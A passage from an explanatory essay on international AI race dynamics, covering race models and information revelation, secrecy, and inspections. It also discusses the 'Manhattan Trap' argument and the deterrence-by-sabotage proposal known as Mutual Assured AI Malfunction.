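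But when enmity is 0.5 in the table, a team that already knows its own capability makes the race safer by learning its rival's, because it sometimes finds that it is far enough ahead to be careful. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this effect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), using a model in which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Revealing capabilities reduces the danger if the rivals turn out to be far apart and increases it if they are close. Whether it helps on average depends on how decisive a small lead is.

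*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, gives more attention to the state that is behind than the 2016 model does. In the 2016 model, the stronger team always wins when capabilities are public, so only its precautions matter. If the weaker side has some chance of winning, its precautions matter too, and it may take large risks because careful work would leave it second. A longer lead can therefore make the leader more careful without making the whole race safer.

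The 2016 model also assumes that precautions always slow a developer down. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. Some precautions might have saved it time.

### Hiding techniques and hiding progress

A company can hide its techniques to keep a rival from copying them, and hide its progress to keep the rival from knowing who is ahead and by how much. It can also do one without the other, as OpenAI did when it sold access to o1 but kept its training methods secret.

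Secrecy about techniques protects a lead directly. Secrecy about progress may delay a rival's decision to compete, but it can also keep a rival racing out of fear. Truman's public announcement of the hydrogen bomb programme hastened the Soviet decision to compete. During the Second World War, the Allies could not safely slow down because they did not know how far behind the German atomic project was. In terms of the race models, accurate news of the gap would have shown them that they had time to spare.

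Large AI projects are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman think a rival could track one through its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities. These signs show how much compute a country has, but not whether its researchers have found a much better method. A spy or inspector inside an AI company could find that out, but might learn the method too.

Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that they threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this problem the main reason arms control is rare. Amodei's evaluators would face a milder version of it, because they would not work for a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre and report only whether the centre was following the rules. They call this idea speculative, and both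 states would have to trust the inspecting system.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government-led race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start by assuming, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If rivals can spy on the leader's project, they can steal its results and keep up. If they can't, they may attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, because they would be unable to defend themselves afterwards.

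The leader could escape the dilemma in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman reject each of them:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would have no reason to race.
- It might deceive them about its progress, but the project would be too large to hide.
- They might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could afford precautions.

They conclude that both states would prefer restraint if each could trust the other. They illustrate this with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state builds superintelligence, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice if:

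10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/9

A state therefore needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival won't race, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. But that figure depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If building superintelligence alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be 50 per cent confident. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence might put the value that high.

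Spying can also partly succeed, which neither half of the dilemma covers. Atomic spies closed only part of the American lead over the Soviet Union, and stolen methods would not end China's shortage of chips. Spying might therefore leave the leader ahead but keep the follower close enough not to feel desperate.

An attack is also not certain if spying fails. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the United States expected to be able to deter a nuclear-armed China, whereas under their assumptions nobody could deter the owner of a superintelligence. Their case would then depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, which they accept for the sake of argument.

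### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to interfere with an attempt to dominate through AI, but they think the threat could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has less reason to try. The attacks could escalate in steps:

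1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Protecting a project against all of this would be hard. According to the paper, building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. The paper recommends that states agree on what each step means, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves ordinary customers.

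In this scheme, spying helps prevent war because a state that can see its rival's project need not assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise American companies to protect their models against terrorists but not to attempt complete protection against other great powers. Complete protection would take years, drive away many Chinese researchers and make sabotage more likely. Parrack does want protection against foreign states, because he thinks the lead cannot be relied on without it.

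Hendrycks and colleagues also trust agreements less than Katzke and Futerman do, and expect states to break treaties not backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think that once governments understand the dangers of a race, even imperfect inspections would let them trust each other.

Their proposal has weaknesses of its own. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it isn't obvious which step should trigger sabotage. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, especially if AI is speeding up the research. Secret sabotage also deters a victim only if the victim knows it was sabotaged. Because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, a state might miss a real attack or retaliate for one that never happened.

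Threats to bomb data centres may not be believable either, since carrying them out could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would usually be enough, but these may only delay a developer, which can repair its machines and resume training if it has copies of its weights and code. Repeated attacks could still delay it by months each time, which may be enough for a follower six months behind to catch up.
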